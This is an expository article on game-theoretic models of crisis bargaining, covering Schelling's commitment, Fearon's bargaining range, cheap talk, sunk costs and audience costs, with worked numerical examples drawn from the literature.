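# Costly signals, audience costs and private information in crisis bargaining games

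## What is a crisis bargaining game, and what does the simplest version assume?

A crisis bargaining game is a mathematical model of a dispute between two sides, usually states, in which each side can make demands or threats, back down, or go to war. Political scientists use these games to study why some crises end quietly and others end in fighting, even though war destroys things that both sides value. The models come from game theory, which studies decisions where one person's best choice depends on what someone else chooses. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because what one side can get depends on what the other side decides to do. He counted silent manoeuvres, such as occupying territory, as bargaining moves alongside explicit offers.

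### A dispute with two moves

In a simple example, a defender holds a prize, such as a province or a strait, that a challenger wants. The challenger moves first and either stays out or attacks, meaning it tries to seize the prize. If it attacks, the defender either yields or fights, and war breaks out only if the defender fights.

The challenger values the prize at 60, and the defender values it at either 100 or 40. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting reduces the challenger's payoff by 40 and the defender's by 30. War is therefore worth ½ × 60 − 40 = −10 to the challenger. It is worth ½ × 100 − 30 = 20 to a defender that values the prize at 100, and ½ × 40 − 30 = −10 to one that values it at 40.

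Capability is a side's chance of winning a war. Resolve is its willingness to fight, which depends on how much it values the prize relative to the cost of war. Both versions of the defender have the same capability and differ only in resolve, so they are called the high-resolve and low-resolve defenders.

| Outcome | Challenger | High-resolve defender | Low-resolve defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | 100 | 40 |
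| Challenger attacks, defender yields | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenger attacks, defender fights | −10 | 20 | −10 |

The units are arbitrary. Who fights depends on how the players rank the outcomes. The high-resolve defender prefers war to surrender, the low-resolve defender prefers surrender to war, and the challenger wants the prize but would rather go without it than fight a war.

### When the challenger knows whom it faces

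If the challenger knows the defender's resolve, we can solve the game by backward induction. We start at the last decision, work out what the player there would choose, and then move back to the decision before it.

If attacked, a high-resolve defender gets 20 from fighting and 0 from yielding, so it fights. The challenger foresees this and stays out, because it would get −10 from attacking and gets 0 from staying out. A low-resolve defender gets −10 from fighting and 0 from yielding, so it yields. The challenger foresees this and attacks, because it gets 60 from attacking and would get 0 from staying out. The high-resolve defender keeps the prize and the low-resolve defender hands it over, and no one fights in either case.

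In *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) gets the same result from a slightly longer game. The challenger escalates, the defender resists or gives in, and if the defender resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. A weak challenger would lose 12 in a war and 10 by backing down, so it would back down. The defender can therefore safely resist, so the weak challenger never escalates. A tough challenger would lose only 1 in a war, so it would attack if the defender resisted. The defender would lose 15 in that war and 10 by giving in, so it gives in. War never occurs in either case, and Slantchev closes by asking his students whether that is reasonable in a model of crises.

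These solutions depend on discarding empty threats. A threat is credible if the player making it would want to carry it out when the time came. The older concept of Nash equilibrium requires only that no player could gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same, which allows some empty threats. In the base game, for example, suppose the low-resolve defender plans to fight if attacked, and the challenger expects this and stays out. The defender then never has to carry out the plan, which would cost it 10. Neither side gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the challenger has no good reason to believe the plan. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, excluded such threats with subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each strategy to be a best response from every point in the game onward, including points that the players never reach. In the base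 game, only the solution from backward induction meets this requirement.

### When the defender's resolve is hidden

Governments rarely know how much an opponent values what is in dispute. Suppose, then, that the defender knows its own valuation, but the challenger knows only that there is a 40% chance that the defender has high resolve. The defender's valuation is now private information, which the challenger can only estimate. Game theorists call each possible version of a player a type, and the probability that the opponent assigns to each type a belief. They represent this uncertainty by adding a chance move at the start of the game that picks the defender's type and reveals it only to the defender.

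Nothing changes at the last move: the high-resolve type fights and the low-resolve type yields. But the challenger has to make one choice that covers both. If it thinks high resolve has probability q, attacking is worth

q × (−10) + (1 − q) × 60 = 60 − 70q.

Staying out is worth 0 to the challenger, so it attacks whenever q is below 6/7, or about 86%. When q is 40%, attacking is worth 32, so the challenger attacks. War now occurs in the 40% of cases where it meets a defender that fights.

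The challenger was right to take the gamble, because the odds were good, even though it sometimes goes badly. Knowing the defender's type would raise the challenger's average payoff only from 32 to 36. The challenger's ignorance hurts the high-resolve defender far more, because that defender ends up in a war worth 20 instead of keeping a prize worth 100. The low-resolve defender loses the prize whether or not the challenger knows its type. The high-resolve defender therefore has a strong motive to reveal itself, but an announcement would not work, because a low-resolve defender could make the same announcement and, if believed, keep a prize worth 40.

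Below the 6/7 threshold, the challenger always attacks, and the chance of war equals the chance that the defender has high resolve. A rise in that chance from 40% to 80% therefore doubles the risk of war. Above the threshold, the challenger stays out and the risk falls to zero. War is most likely when the chance of high resolve is just below 6/7, so the defender is probably resolute but the challenger is not deterred.

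### Learning from what an opponent does

In the base game the defender does nothing before the attack, so the challenger has no reason to revise its 40% estimate. Suppose instead that the defender can first mobilise troops. If it does, the challenger should consider how often each type of defender would mobilise and revise its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The revised probability that the defender has high resolve is the probability that it has high resolve and mobilises, divided by the total probability that it mobilises.

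If the high-resolve type always mobilises and the low-resolve type does so half the time, the challenger's belief that it faces the high-resolve type rises after mobilisation to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%, but it still attacks. For the belief to reach 6/7, the low-resolve type would have to mobilise no more than one time in nine. If both types always mobilise, the belief stays at 40%.

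In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy must be the best available given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The analyst therefore has to solve for strategies and beliefs together. In the base game's equilibrium, the challenger holds its 40% belief and attacks, the high-resolve defender fights, and the low-resolve defender yields.

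In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Slantchev (2017) works through a case in which the opening move does carry information. He takes the escalation game above and hides the challenger's type from the defender, the reverse of the base game. The defender resists if it thinks the chance of a tough challenger is below 80%. If its initial estimate of that chance, p, is above 80%, both types escalate and the defender gives in, so there is no war. If p is lower, the tough challenger always escalates and the weak one bluffs with probability p / (4(1 − p)). This rate leaves the defender's revised belief at 80%, where it is indifferent between resisting and giving in, and it resists half the time. With p at 50%, the weak challenger bluffs a quarter of the time, and war breaks out in a quarter of all cases.

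This game has no equilibrium in which escalation proves toughness. If it did, the defender would always give in to escalation, and the weak challenger would start escalating too. Slantchev also acknowledges a weakness in the solution concept. If neither type ever escalates in equilibrium, the defender's belief after an escalation is undefined under Bayes' rule (zero divided by zero), so the analyst may assign any belief. The defender could then deter both types by treating escalation as a sign of weakness, although the tough type has more reason to escalate. Slantchev rejects such solutions as unreasonable.

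### What the simple game leaves out

The base game has two players who each act as a single mind, calculate correctly and meet only once. The prize changes hands whole or not at all, so they can't compromise, even though both would usually prefer some division to war. Schelling defended the assumption of rational calculation because it helps people build theory, but he left open whether the results would approximate real behaviour or caricature it. That seems the right way to treat the numbers above. Three of the game's omissions matter most for the study of threats.

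The simplest version leaves out most of the private information in real crises. Even the version with a hidden type hides only the defender's resolve. Governments also keep their capability secret, which has a different effect because the odds of victory change the value of war for both sides. If the low-resolve defender had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth 6 to it, so it would fight. The value of war to the challenger would fall from −10 to −34. A challenger that doesn't know the defender's capability is therefore unsure both whether the defender will fight and how bad the fight would be. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* models a crisis in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve, and in that model the state with greater resolve does not always prevail.

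The base game also leaves out signals and their costs. The political scientist James Fearon (2002) similarly criticised classical deterrence theory for concentrating on the challenger's decision to attack and neglecting what states do strategically before it. These earlier moves are often costly. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished sunk costs, which a leader incurs immediately, as when mobilising troops, from tied hands, which create costs only if the leader fails to follow through.

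Finally, the base game leaves out an audience at home. A defender that yields gets 0, whatever its leader has promised in public. Schelling had already noticed that this is unrealistic. He observed that negotiators often seem to make public statements to stir up opinion that will then prevent them from conceding, and that if the other side can see this happening, the negotiators' opening position becomes hard to move.

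### Schelling on commitment, and the tools that followed

That remark applied a more general idea called commitment, which is that a side can gain by giving up some of its own freedom to choose. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he thought of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

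Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* illustrates commitment with a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying he will go no higher doesn't prove that he won't. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, paying more would leave him worse off than not buying. A seller who knows about the bet can then only take the offer or leave it.

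The same device would protect the low-resolve defender. If yielding meant forfeiting more than 10, that defender would rather fight, and a challenger that knew this would stay out. The defender would then keep its prize without forfeiting anything. Schelling also warned that both sides may bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, which would leave them stuck with incompatible positions.

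He also distinguished two kinds of threat, which correspond closely to the two types of defender. A high-resolve defender that threatens to fight is only reporting its incentives. A low-resolve defender that makes the same threat would not want to carry it out, before or after the attack, so it needs some way to change its incentives or misrepresent them.

"The Art of Commitment", a chapter of Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, examines how a state can convince others of its intentions. Schelling argues that deterrence depends on intentions, although military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities, and that a state's own intentions are the hardest thing to communicate. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that they would defend France. His remedy is for a state to put itself in a position from which retreat is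 impossible or ruinous, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. His best example is the Western garrison in Berlin. Some 12,000 Allied soldiers, 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it nearly impossible for their governments to stay out. He adds that governments can also stake their honour and reputation on a response, but that such pledges carry less weight if governments make them for every small piece of territory.

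Schelling reasoned mostly from examples, and other people built the mathematics. Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of that mathematics back to Schelling's 1960 book. John Nash had published his equilibrium concept by 1951, but most game theorists of that decade studied coalitions and paid little attention to timing or information. Myerson wrote his essay for a conference in Schelling's honour, so it is probably somewhat generous, but documents support his account. John Harsanyi first signalled his interest in games without binding agreements in a 1961 footnote replying to Schelling's criticism, and Selten credited Schelling with raising the problem of commitment. Harsanyi worked out games with incomplete information in 1967–68. Selten in 1975, and David Kreps and Robert Wilson in 1982, developed equilibrium concepts for games in which players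 move in sequence and must form beliefs as they play.

Students of international crises took longer to adopt these tools. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* models a nuclear crisis as a sequence of moves under incomplete information. It opens with the complaint that scholars recognised such uncertainty as essential to crises but had generally not modelled it explicitly.

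## Why would rivals with private information fight when a deal is available?

In the base game, one side must take the whole prize, and some of its wars happen only because of that rule. If the challenger could demand a share instead, it could safely demand 80%. The high-resolve defender values the prize at 100 and war at 20, so it would settle for keeping a fifth. An 80% share is worth 48 to the challenger, while attacking was worth only 32, so it would take the deal and there would be no war. But when the probability of high resolve is below about 17%, the challenger does better by demanding everything and fighting the occasional defender that resists.

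Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, built a general theory from this kind of reasoning. He argued that even when each side expects to gain more from war than it would lose, both would do better to agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses from fighting. Many scholars had thought such expectations were enough to explain war, but Fearon's argument implies that an explanation must also show what stops rational governments from finding such a deal.

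### The bargaining range

The challenger, A, and the defender, B, each value the whole prize at 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, each measured relative to how much that side values the prize, so a government that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if it expects little damage. A low cost means high resolve.

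War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If a deal gives A the share x, B keeps 1 − x. The deal beats war for A when

x > p − a,

and it beats war for B when 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which rearranges to

x < p + b.

Both sides prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. This bargaining range has width a + b, so it exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's illustration, two people can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30.

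The result needs three assumptions. First, both sides must recognise that A has one true chance of winning, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither side can prefer risk, so each must find half the prize at least as good as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon thinks this is plausible for leaders who want to keep their territory and power, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the prize must be divisible. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne disputed by France and Prussia before their 1870 war, but governments can often add money or link a second issue to balance a deal. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could logically cause war but suspects that domestic politics usually explains why leaders can't divide a prize.

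Fearon also treats each state as a single actor that bears the costs of its own wars. A leader who gains from war while soldiers and citizens suffer its costs may prefer fighting to every available deal. Fearon considers such cases important in practice but leaves them out to isolate what rational states would do.

That leaves two main explanations. One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it, which the rest of this section covers. The other is a commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has private information. Both sides can see a deal that is better than war, but at least one of them would later have reason to break it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Both governments may have wanted to avoid the war that followed.

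### The trade-off between risk and return

In Fearon's model of private information, A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. If A knew B's cost of fighting, b, it would demand p + b, the most that B would concede. But A doesn't know b, so it has to choose between a modest demand that B would accept whatever its cost and a larger one that B would reject if its cost were low.

Let p be 0.5 and A's cost 0.1, and suppose A thinks that B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4 with equal likelihood. War is then worth 0.4 to A. If A demands x, B fights when its cost is below x − 0.5. For demands between 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of war is therefore (x − 0.5) / 0.4, and A's expected payoff is

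U(x) = [(x − 0.5) / 0.4] × 0.4 + [(0.9 − x) / 0.4] × x
= −2.5x² + 3.25x − 0.5.

The slope of this curve is 3.25 − 5x, which reaches zero at x = 0.65. At that demand, the chance of war is 0.15 / 0.4, or 37.5%.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A could get half the prize for certain by demanding 0.5, because even a B with no cost of fighting would accept. A deal is therefore available in every one of these wars. A demands more because most versions of B would concede more. The higher demand raises A's average payoff by less than 0.06, carries a risk of war greater than one in three, and lowers B's average payoff by about 0.12, from 0.5 to 0.378. The difference between B's loss and A's gain is the expected cost of war.

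If B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum m, the same algebra gives a best demand of p + (m − a) / 2 and a chance of war of (m − a) / 2m, as long as a is below m. A demands more as its own cost falls, and the risk of war rises towards 50% as that cost approaches zero. In the example, once A's cost reaches 0.4, A makes only the safe demand. Fearon proves for a broad family of distributions that if A's own cost is small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

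### When the secret is strength

In this example, B's private information is its resolve. A knows that war is worth 0.4 to it whichever type of B it faces, so if B refuses an offer, A learns about B's willingness to fight but not about how a war would go. If B's private information were its capability, A would also learn about its own prospects in a war.

Suppose B is strong or weak with equal probability. A has a 30% chance of beating a strong B and a 70% chance of beating a weak one, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. War is then worth 0.25 to A against a strong B, 0.65 against a weak B and 0.45 on average. A strong B accepts demands up to 0.35, and a weak B accepts demands up to 0.75. A's best single demand is 0.75, which is worth 0.5 to A on average and leads to war half the time.

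When B refuses, A learns that B is strong and that war is worth only 0.25 to A, down from its initial average of 0.45. Making an offer can also hurt a side by revealing that it is weak. If B opened by offering A half the prize, A would know that B was weak, because a strong B would never give up so much. That would raise the value A expects from war from 0.45 to 0.65, so A would reject the offer and fight.

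*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) gives a historical example of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office had a fairly good picture of German armaments but was unsure how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

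It is less clear that leaders learn about strength from bargaining in the way the model requires. If they did, diplomatic records should show them inferring from an opponent's firmness that they were more likely to lose a war. In 1995 Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis, although he found that leaders very often revised their views of an opponent's resolve. He suggested that many disagreements about relative strength might come from people's limited ability to reason about something as complicated as war. That would be a problem for the theory, because two perfectly rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate.

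### What holds whatever the order of moves

The 37.5% figure depends on Fearon's rule that A makes one demand and B cannot make a counteroffer. Real crises have no fixed rules about who proposes, how often, or whether a mediator takes part, and small changes to such rules can overturn a model's results. Fey and Ramsay cite Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, who slightly changed the timing in a model with alternating offers and found equilibria with no trade-off between risk and return.

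Fey and Ramsay therefore looked for results that apply to every possible bargaining procedure. They used mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies which outcomes any set of rules could produce.

1. Take any equilibrium of any crisis game, however complicated. It assigns a chance of war and a division of the prize to each pairing of a type of A with a type of B.
2. Replace the game with a simpler one in which each side only reports its type, and a referee imposes the result that those two types would have reached in the original. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new game. If a type could gain by reporting falsely, it could also have gained in the original game by copying another type's moves, and then the original would not have been in equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle, and Fey and Ramsay take it from a 1979 paper by Roger Myerson.
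3. Require agreements to be voluntary. Each side must get at least as much from a settlement as it expects from war, given whatever the offer has taught it about its opponent.
4. Check whether any reporting game meets these conditions and never produces war. If none does, no sequence of offers, threats or mediation can guarantee peace.

Requiring a guarantee of peace narrows the search considerably. If war never happens, a side's private information affects only the terms it can obtain by its report, so every type would give whichever report brought the best terms. A procedure that always keeps the peace must therefore give all types of A the same terms on average, and likewise for B.

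When only resolve is hidden, an arbitrator can guarantee peace by offering A a share p, equal to its chance of winning a war, and B the rest. The most resolute A has no cost of war and insists on at least p, and the most resolute B likewise insists on at least 1 − p. These demands add up to exactly 1, so both sides accept the offer whatever their resolve. If each side's lowest possible cost of war is zero, any procedure that guarantees peace must give A p on average.

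A challenger may still reject arbitration. In the earlier example, A would get 0.5 from the arbitrator but can expect 0.556 by making its own demand. Arbitration would also give every B 0.5. When A makes its own demand, a B with a cost of war below 0.15 fights and gets 0.5 minus that cost, and a B with a higher cost gives in and gets 0.35. Every B therefore does worse than under arbitration, except one with no cost of war, which does equally well.

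When capability is hidden, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace. In the example with the strong and weak B, the strong B insists on 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.65, and a procedure that always avoids war must give the weak B just as much. A expects 0.45 from war on average, so the two sides together require 1.10 of a prize worth 1. Their demands exceed the prize because the strong B knows its own strength, while A bases its demand on the average B.

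Fey and Ramsay show that the risk of war depends on the gap between the average chance of victory for A's strongest type and A's average chance against B's strongest type. If the combined cost of war is smaller than this gap, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. Otherwise, some procedure avoids it. In the example, the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the combined cost is 0.1. An outside power could make such a procedure possible by adding at least 0.1 to what the sides have to divide, although in other cases the necessary subsidy approaches the value of the whole prize.

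Several conclusions hold for any order of moves:

- If resolve is the secret, a type with a lower cost of war does at least as well as one with a higher cost, and runs at least as great a risk of fighting.
- If capability is the secret, a stronger type never does worse than a weaker type of the same side. When extra strength always improves the odds of victory, types fall into at most three groups in order of strength: those that never fight, those that sometimes fight, and those that always do.
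- In either case, some types of a side can expect to do better than others only if there is some chance of war. A government cannot profit from its resolve or strength in a procedure that always keeps the peace.

How much A should demand and the exact risk of war both depend on the bargaining procedure. The results also assume that either side can start a war alone. Conclusions about whether war can occur differ in models where both sides must choose to fight.

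### Why the sides cannot simply tell the truth

If B's silence is the problem, A could ask B what it would fight for. Fearon adds this step by letting B announce anything it likes before A chooses its demand. Making the announcement doesn't reduce B's payoff or bind either side, so it is cheap talk.

Suppose A believed B's claim that war would cost it nothing, and cut its demand from 0.65 to 0.5. Every type of B would then make that claim, including those that would have conceded 0.65 without a fight. A would learn nothing from it and would go back to demanding 0.65, so the chance of war would stay at 37.5%. Fearon proved that this happens in every equilibrium in which A does not randomize its demand, provided that A has a single best demand in the game without talk. He suspected that the result also held for random demands but could not prove it.

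The crisis of July 1914 gives the argument some historical support. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not accept threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Russia would have had reason to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed from other governments how firmly Germany backed Austria, to avoid making Germany look like the aggressor. He also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

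Revealing strength truthfully can be even harder than claiming it credibly, because the information may help an enemy. Russia's leaders were almost certain of beating Japan in 1904, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own largely untested army, and most historians think it would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it. Fearon chose these cases to show that his mechanism was plausible, and they can't show how often it causes wars.

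### When cheap talk can work

The argument that cheap talk conveys no information holds only if every type of B wants the same response from A and loses nothing later by lying. Talk can be informative if either condition fails.

A government that expects more disputes has a reason to protect its reputation for honesty. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, models diplomacy as cheap talk in an infinitely repeated game where states care more about some disputes than others. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while, and so is less likely to get what it wants. It may therefore do better to concede a minor dispute honestly so that it is believed in a major one. Sartori concludes that threats can be credible even without a domestic audience to punish a leader who backs down. The punishment for lying comes from other governments, and it matters only if the state expects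 to need its credibility again soon. Fearon had allowed in a footnote that reputation could work this way between states that meet often enough in similar circumstances.

In Fearon's model, A can only make a demand, so B always gains by seeming tougher. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), by the political scientist Robert Trager, lets a threatened state respond in other ways, such as finding new allies, building arms or striking first. Because a threat can provoke preparations that leave its sender worse off, a government with little at stake may prefer to say nothing, which gives costless words some credibility. The same risk also creates a new route to war, because the paper finds that resolute states sometimes keep quiet about their intentions even when speaking up would have prevented the fighting.

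A state's choice of demands may also convey information. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013) studies costless threats of different sizes. A large demand can signal resolve if making it risks losing a smaller concession that the other side would have granted. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* considers disputes over several issues. A government that names one province as vital may weaken its claim to another, so it has some reason to rank them truthfully. Trager accepts that costless threats sometimes fail completely between bitter adversaries. Each of these mechanisms requires future dealings, a wider choice of responses or a second issue, all of which the one-demand game leaves out.

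Promises of peace face the same difficulty as threats. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet generation after generation, and each time one of them can privately reassure the other. Some groups are peaceful if they feel safe, and others always attack. The listener learns nothing from costless reassurance, because an aggressor also gains when the other side lowers its guard, so both kinds of sender would choose the more soothing message.

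Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that tiny differences in the cost of reassurance would be enough to make it somewhat informative again, provided that it costs an aggressor most. Their proof doesn't establish this. When the costs are tiny, the peaceful sender in the proof reassures the listener and then attacks anyway, and a listener who foresaw the attack would have no reason to cooperate. There is a similar problem with a larger claim in the paper, that costly private reassurance makes conflict less likely to start and that leaks can then lock the groups into lasting peace or lasting conflict. In the private result, people send costly reassurance only after a bad experience with the other group. But by the model's own payoffs, people with a good experience expect to gain more from sending it, since they think the listener is more likely to be peaceful. The finding that costless reassurance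 fails does not depend on either of these steps.

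## When does a costly signal prove resolve?

Talk fails to prove resolve in the one-demand game because a low-resolve defender can say whatever a high-resolve one says. A costly signal is an action that carries a loss, now or later, which makes it less attractive to the low-resolve type. How much the signal proves depends on the size of the loss and when the sender incurs it.

In 1997, Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. A sunk cost can't change whether the sender would later fight, because the money is gone either way. Tied hands can, because a defender is penalized only if it backs down when attacked. The usual example is an audience cost, the political penalty a leader faces for retreating from a public threat. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces tied hands to Schelling's idea of commitment.

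We can try both in the base game by letting the defender send a signal before the challenger moves. The defender has high resolve with probability 40%. Keeping the prize in peace is worth 100 to the high-resolve type and 40 to the low-resolve type, war is worth 20 and −10 respectively, and yielding is worth 0 to both. The challenger attacks unless it thinks there is at least a 6/7 chance that the defender would fight. Without a signal, war occurs 40% of the time, and a defender that doesn't yet know its own type has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

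### Paying up front

Suppose the defender can pay a sunk cost m, perhaps by holding an expensive military exercise far from the disputed territory. If the challenger treats payment as proof of high resolve, it stays out if the defender pays and attacks otherwise. The high-resolve defender gets 100 − m by paying and 20 by not paying, so it pays as long as m is below 80. The low-resolve defender gets 40 − m by paying and 0 by not paying, so it gains nothing by paying once m reaches 40.

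Any cost between 40 and 80 therefore supports a separating equilibrium, in which the two types act differently and the challenger learns which one it faces. At the lowest such cost, 40, war never happens. The low-resolve defender gives up the prize and the high-resolve defender keeps it for a net payoff of 60, so the defender's expected payoff is 0.4 × 60 = 24.

The signal costs both types of defender the same here. It works because deterring an attack is worth 80 to the high-resolve defender and only 40 to the low-resolve one. In other games the cost differs by type. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives an example in which escalation costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. Victory is worth 10, so the weak challenger would not escalate even if it were certain to win.

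A sunk cost below 40 can't separate the types, but it still helps. A cost of 20, for example, produces a semi-separating equilibrium like the one in the escalation game described earlier, in which the types act differently only some of the time. The high-resolve defender always pays, and the low-resolve defender bluffs by paying one time in nine. The challenger therefore believes with probability exactly 6/7 that a defender that pays has high resolve, and it attacks half of the defenders that pay. The probability of war falls to 20%, and the defender's expected payoff is 16.

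The low-resolve defender would bluff one time in nine at any sunk cost below 40, because that rate keeps the challenger indifferent about attacking. A higher cost makes the challenger attack less often. Slantchev finds the same pattern when he lowers the weak challenger's cost from 11 to 7. The weak challenger bluffs exactly as often as it did when escalation was free, but the defender resists 15% of the time instead of 50%, so war is much less likely.

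### Paying only after a retreat

If an audience cost of 5 replaces the sunk cost, a low-resolve defender attacked after a public threat gets −5 by yielding and −10 by fighting, so it still yields. It again bluffs one time in nine. To remove the gain from bluffing, the challenger has to attack 8/9 of the defenders that make the threat, since 1/9 × 40 − 8/9 × 5 = 0. The probability of war is 0.4 × 8/9, or about 36%, and the defender's expected payoff is about 11.6, barely better than with no signal.

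If the audience cost is 15 instead, yielding after a threat would give the low-resolve defender −15, so it would rather fight for −10. This is lock-in, where backing down has become worse than war. Both types make the threat and would carry it out, so the challenger stays out. There is no war, no one pays the audience cost, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64.

This is a pooling equilibrium, meaning that the types act alike. The challenger learns nothing and still thinks there is a 40% chance of high resolve. It stays out because a defender of either type would now stand firm. The large audience cost has made an irresolute defender behave like a resolute one, so it has not proved that the defender was resolute. Schelling's house buyer wanted his bet to change his behavior in the same way.

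A bluff can also succeed through pooling, where both types of defender make the same threat. If the challenger is initially 90% sure that the defender has high resolve, both types could make a threat with an audience cost of only 5. The threat would not change the challenger's belief, which is already above the 6/7 threshold, so the low-resolve defender would keep its prize even though it would have yielded to an attack.

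### Why Fearon's leaders never bluff

The small signals above produce a lot of bluffing, but Fearon found none with either kind of signal because his leaders can choose how large a signal to send. In the sunk-cost game, a high-resolve defender that pays 20 expects 40, but it could get almost 60 by paying slightly more than 40. The challenger should believe the larger payment, because a low-resolve defender would lose by making it even if no attack followed. Game theorists call this reasoning the intuitive criterion, and it rules out equilibria that depend on the challenger interpreting an unexpected signal implausibly. With audience costs, a high-resolve leader can distinguish itself even more easily, since it can promise more and expect never to incur the cost of backing down.

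Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, attributes the absence of bluffing under tied hands to leaders' freedom to set the cost of backing down as high as they like. Leaders who care a great deal about the prize can create unlimited costs, which they never have to bear because the opponent gives way. If the size of the signal is limited, bluffing can return. Fearon noted as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in his model does not seem to operate in every real case.

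### Challengers that no threat deters

So far, every challenger has preferred staying out to fighting a war, and tied hands have looked better in every respect, provided they are tight enough. Suppose instead that one challenger in five values the prize at 100. War is worth ½ × 100 − 40 = 10 to that kind of challenger, so it attacks even a defender that is certain to fight. The defender can't tell which kind it faces.

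The sunk cost needed to separate the types drops to 32, because a low-resolve defender who imitates the signal now keeps the prize only 80% of the time. War occurs when a high-resolve defender meets an undeterrable challenger, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. The defender's expected payoff is 20.8.

With an audience cost of 15, the low-resolve defender still locks itself in. It keeps the prize 80% of the time and fights a war worth −10 the other 20%, so its average payoff is 30. The defender's overall expected payoff is 51.6. But every undeterrable challenger now meets a defender that fights, so war occurs in 20% of cases. In 12% of all cases, the war involves a low-resolve defender that would have handed over the prize if it hadn't made the threat.

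The example reproduces Fearon's other main result, that leaders do better on average by tying their hands even though this creates a greater risk of war than sunk costs do. The extra wars occur when a low-resolve defender promises to fight, is challenged anyway, and keeps its promise. In hindsight the defender would have done better not to make the promise, but the risk was worth taking before the challenger moved.

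Locking in gains the low-resolve defender 40 when it deters an attack and loses it 10 when it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if at least one challenger in five can be deterred. If nine in ten can't be, the low-resolve defender prefers to say nothing. It also prefers silence to bluffing with an audience cost of 5, because it would incur that cost 90% of the time and save a prize worth 40 only 10% of the time. The small audience cost that failed to separate the types earlier now separates them. War is still frequent, at 36%, but only because the high-resolve defender so often meets a challenger that can't be deterred.

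### Choosing the signal before knowing one's resolve

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to large sunk costs and unconvincing threats for a state that can't create large audience costs. The state commits to a rule that links its resolve to visible actions before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. Once it learns its resolve, it takes the action the rule prescribes, but it remains free to fight or yield if attacked.

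Suppose a rule makes the high-resolve defender pay 1 and the low-resolve defender pay nothing. As long as the rule holds, the low-resolve type can't imitate the payment, so the challenger can believe it. There is no war when all challengers are deterrable, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.4 × 99 = 39.6, compared with 24 for an ordinary sunk cost. Most of the ordinary sunk cost is needed to discourage imitation. Because the rule already prevents imitation, the payment only has to let the challenger tell the two types apart.

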